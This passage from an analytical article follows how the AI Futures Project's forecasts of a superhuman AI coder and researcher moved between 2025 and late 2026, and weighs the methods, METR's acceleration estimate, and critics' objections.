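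That step contained a bug. When AI multiplied the speed of progress by 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the team intended the multiplier to be 1.87 halfway, but the code gave 3.06. The error made the median about nine months too early. In May 2025, after other criticism, Lifland had already moved the first method's median from 2027 to 2029 and the second's from 2028 to 2030. His overall forecast had been 2030 from the start because he distrusted his models.

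### The December 2025 model

In December 2025 the team replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how a company's AI improves as its effective compute grows. The forecaster first chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need, which Kokotajlo set at three years of work with 80% success. The model then calculates how much effective compute would produce that horizon.

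The bigger change was in how automation feeds back into progress. The model treats research roughly as

research effort = experiments run × value of each experiment

AI that can code raises the first factor, but only until the company runs short of chips for experiments. The second factor depends on what the team calls research taste, the judgement needed to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from them. Lifland first assumed that the best researcher at a company gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median one. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient. This raises effective compute, which makes the AI better at both coding and research taste.

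Once AI does all the coding, extra coding ability adds little, and whether progress accelerates depends on the AI's judgement. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 50% more research effort than the last. If the AI's judgement improves by 60% with each doubling, the next doubling takes 94% as long as the last (1.5/1.6), and progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. If judgement improves by only 40%, the next doubling takes 7% longer, and progress slows unless the company gets more chips. Nobody has measured either quantity well, so simulations of the same model range from superintelligence within months of a superhuman AI researcher to an acceleration that dies out.

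The new model's date for a superhuman coder was 2032, up from 2027 or 2028 in the old one. The team attributed the delay more to better modelling than to new evidence. They said the modelling change mattered mainly because the new model assumed a much smaller AI speedup to research before AI could do all the coding. Kokotajlo also thought that events were running behind the scenario. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes him as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" and that his own date was now "around 2030".

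### Earlier again in April and August

The dates began to move back within months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four reasons for bringing them forward:

- METR had released its new task set.
- New models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend.
- The forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).
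- Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the horizon he required from three years to one.

The change in doubling time probably mattered most. In a simple extrapolation from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes, Kokotajlo's new doubling time moves the date of a three-year horizon forward by a year and a half. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one moves the date forward another six months.

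By August the team no longer trusted the time horizon as its main guide. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that it was unclear which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also said that people disagree strongly about how much the trend bends upwards, which can change the forecast date a great deal. Critics had made much the same objection to the 2025 forecast.

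They added two other ways to set the threshold. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, to the level they would expect from a company with an automated coder. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates coding uplift. They assumed that uplift minus one, the part AI adds, grows exponentially:

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

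Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. AI's contribution must then grow 19-fold, or 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. The date is sensitive to inputs that are hard to measure:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months, from Anthropic's staff surveys | November 2027 |
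| 4, the average in Anthropic's April survey | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2, the top of METR's trial result | 5 months | May 2029 |

METR thought its trial understated uplift, and Anthropic's staff probably overstated theirs, so the true uplift is very likely between the figures in the last two rows, though those figures date from 20 months apart.

Kokotajlo was encouraged that time horizon, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date in the full model. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that supported what they already believed. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results beforehand. The three forecasters' predictions also differed more than the three methods' results. For an automated coder, Kokotajlo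 gave an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030, while Brendan Halstead's extended to January 2050 and Lifland's to October 2070.

The team also compared real events with *AI 2027*. In April it put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70 to 90%. Kokotajlo calculated that a pace of 75% would mean an automated coder in mid-2027, and 60% early 2028. Some of the increase may come from changes to the grading, because the team dropped older predictions about benchmarks and compute and began to grade public and internal uplift separately. The team called its prediction of public attention to AI its biggest error, but uplift was also far behind. An earlier grading put uplift at only 17% of the predicted level, partly because the team later decided that AI had been less useful in early 2025 than it had assumed. Revenue was at 80% in that grading and later overtook the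 scenario.

From August the forecasts were also explicitly conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing down. Before then, some of the forecasters had assumed this and others hadn't thought much about it.

### The forecast of 10 November

Five days after METR's report came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They began by separating AI's contribution from the total acceleration. METR had attributed perhaps 80% of the twofold acceleration to AI. Speed-ups multiply, so the natural way to take 80% of a doubling is

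2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

which they round to 1.7. If the total acceleration were 1.3, the lowest value that METR said would not surprise it, AI's part would be only 1.2. At METR's high value of 3, it would be 2.4. With a doubling of which AI explains half instead of 80%, it would be 1.4.

In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of progress accelerating by a factor of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%. If progress grows with the square root of labour, that acceleration needs an uplift of about 2.9 across all of AI research. Kokotajlo had assumed an uplift of 2 for coding alone. One of the estimates he relied on, from Ryan Greenblatt, was an uplift of 1.7 for AI research as a whole, which would make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

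The December 2025 revision pushed the dates back mainly by assuming little acceleration before full coding automation, an assumption that METR's estimate directly contradicts. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in the model's settings and structure but reached no firm conclusion. They calculated that an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, uplift had been among the measures furthest behind the scenario. AI's usefulness can hardly have changed that much in one summer, so at least one of the two estimates must be badly wrong.

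They then tried several ways of getting from the new rate to a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty in the inputs is treated |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of work at each automation level | Late 2027 |
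| Extend the growth in uplift per index point, using staff reports | December 2027 |
| The same, assuming no meaningful automation a year ago | July 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | Median of February 2027 |

Most simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, so the dates they give may be too late. Davidson's model assumes that AI can accelerate its own progress on a fixed stock of chips, which is one of the main points in dispute.

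The last method runs the existing model many times with different settings and keeps only the runs in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matches METR's figures. In the median remaining run, AI already had the judgement of a median human researcher in September 2026, and automation then speeds up the remaining progress. Keeping only runs that also had an acceleration of 1.2 in May gives a later date, because going from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is a slower rise than in most of the runs that match METR's figures.

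The forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive at some point in 2027, though not necessarily in February, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. This is the team's definition of AGI, so theirs is one of the earliest detailed forecasts of AGI. They called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They also warned that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher and perhaps the model itself, in which case a six-month lead like OpenBrain's would offer little protection.

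### Several methods, one source

Most of the seven dates fall between February and December 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because most of them depend on Anthropic's data. The benchmark scores, the automation levels and the staff reports all describe the same company over the same months. METR's estimate, which Lifland and colleagues call their biggest single source, depends on evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted. If Anthropic's recent models did unusually well for a temporary reason, such as one very large training run, several of the methods would be wrong in the same direction.

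Data from another laboratory would be a better check. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) points out that OpenAI's data, published eight days after the forecast, show only a small increase in the company's rate of progress.

Another weakness of filtering the model is that it assumes the model and the measurement are both right. The team had just found that the observed acceleration was very unlikely under its model. That could mean that one of the model's rare paths occurred, but it could also mean that the model is wrong or that the measurement is too high.

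An invented example shows how much the third possibility could matter. Suppose the model is right to give a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more. Suppose also that METR would report a figure like the one it did half the time if the acceleration were really that high, and a tenth of the time if it were lower. The chance that it really is that high is then

(0.04 × 0.5) / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 17%

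Anyone who trusts either the model or the measurement should therefore doubt the other, but the February date requires trust in both. The extrapolation of research judgement avoids part of this problem because it uses less of the model, so its dates of July and September deserve more weight.

Both methods still need an estimate of how good AI's research judgement is now, and the evidence conflicts. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research decisions whose outcomes can be checked. But METR's tests of evaluation design and OpenAI researchers' accounts suggest that people still supply most of the good ideas. If AI matches the median researcher only where answers are easy to check, the surviving runs start with AI's research judgement set too high.

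People can test the February median soon. If the filtered model is right, there is an even chance that by the end of that month a leading company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. If a laboratory still depends on people for its main ideas in summer 2027, that would be strong evidence against the filtered model, though the milestone could still arrive late in 2027.

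### Who moved and who did not

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, moved at least as far. Speaking for himself, he said there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

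Ajeya Cotra wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. These reactions add little independent support, because Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano, and both were responding to the same report as the AI Futures Project. Mother Jones reports that most people in AI safety still think the most extreme risks are years rather than months away.

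Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He also asks why anyone needed METR's confirmation to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. That is a fair question for Lifland, whose median moved by about three years in under three months. A forecaster who moves that far on one report either gave earlier evidence too little weight or is giving that report too much.

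In September, before METR's report, Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In a simple model of this loop, each gain in capability lets AI produce a further gain r times as large. The gains then add up to 1 / (1 − r) times the original one, and they run away only if r reaches 1. Naam's estimate corresponds to an r between 0.1 and 0.2, at which feedback adds 11 to 25% to progress from other sources.

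r would have to be about 0.4 for AI to make progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's estimate therefore suggests that the loop is two to four times as strong as Naam thought, but still less than half as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself. This calculation is crude because a speed-up measured over one year is not the same as the long-run strength of the loop. The AI Futures Project's case also depends on r rising as AI takes over more of the work, so a value of 0.4 today would not reassure its forecasters. They need evidence of how quickly r is rising, which they don't have.

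In November Naam added that the original *AI 2027* forecast overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. The comparison is a little unfair, because the scenario used METR's scale and its authors had said that real work would be harder. Also, at a four-month doubling time, task length grows by a factor of 100 in only about 27 months. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks is growing slowly. If that continues, the gap will widen.

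He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. METR had ruled out training compute as the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. The two analyses could both be partly right, because spending also buys experiments, data and staff. If such inputs explain half of a twofold acceleration, AI contributed a factor of about 1.4, and the AI Futures Project should keep a different, slower set of runs.
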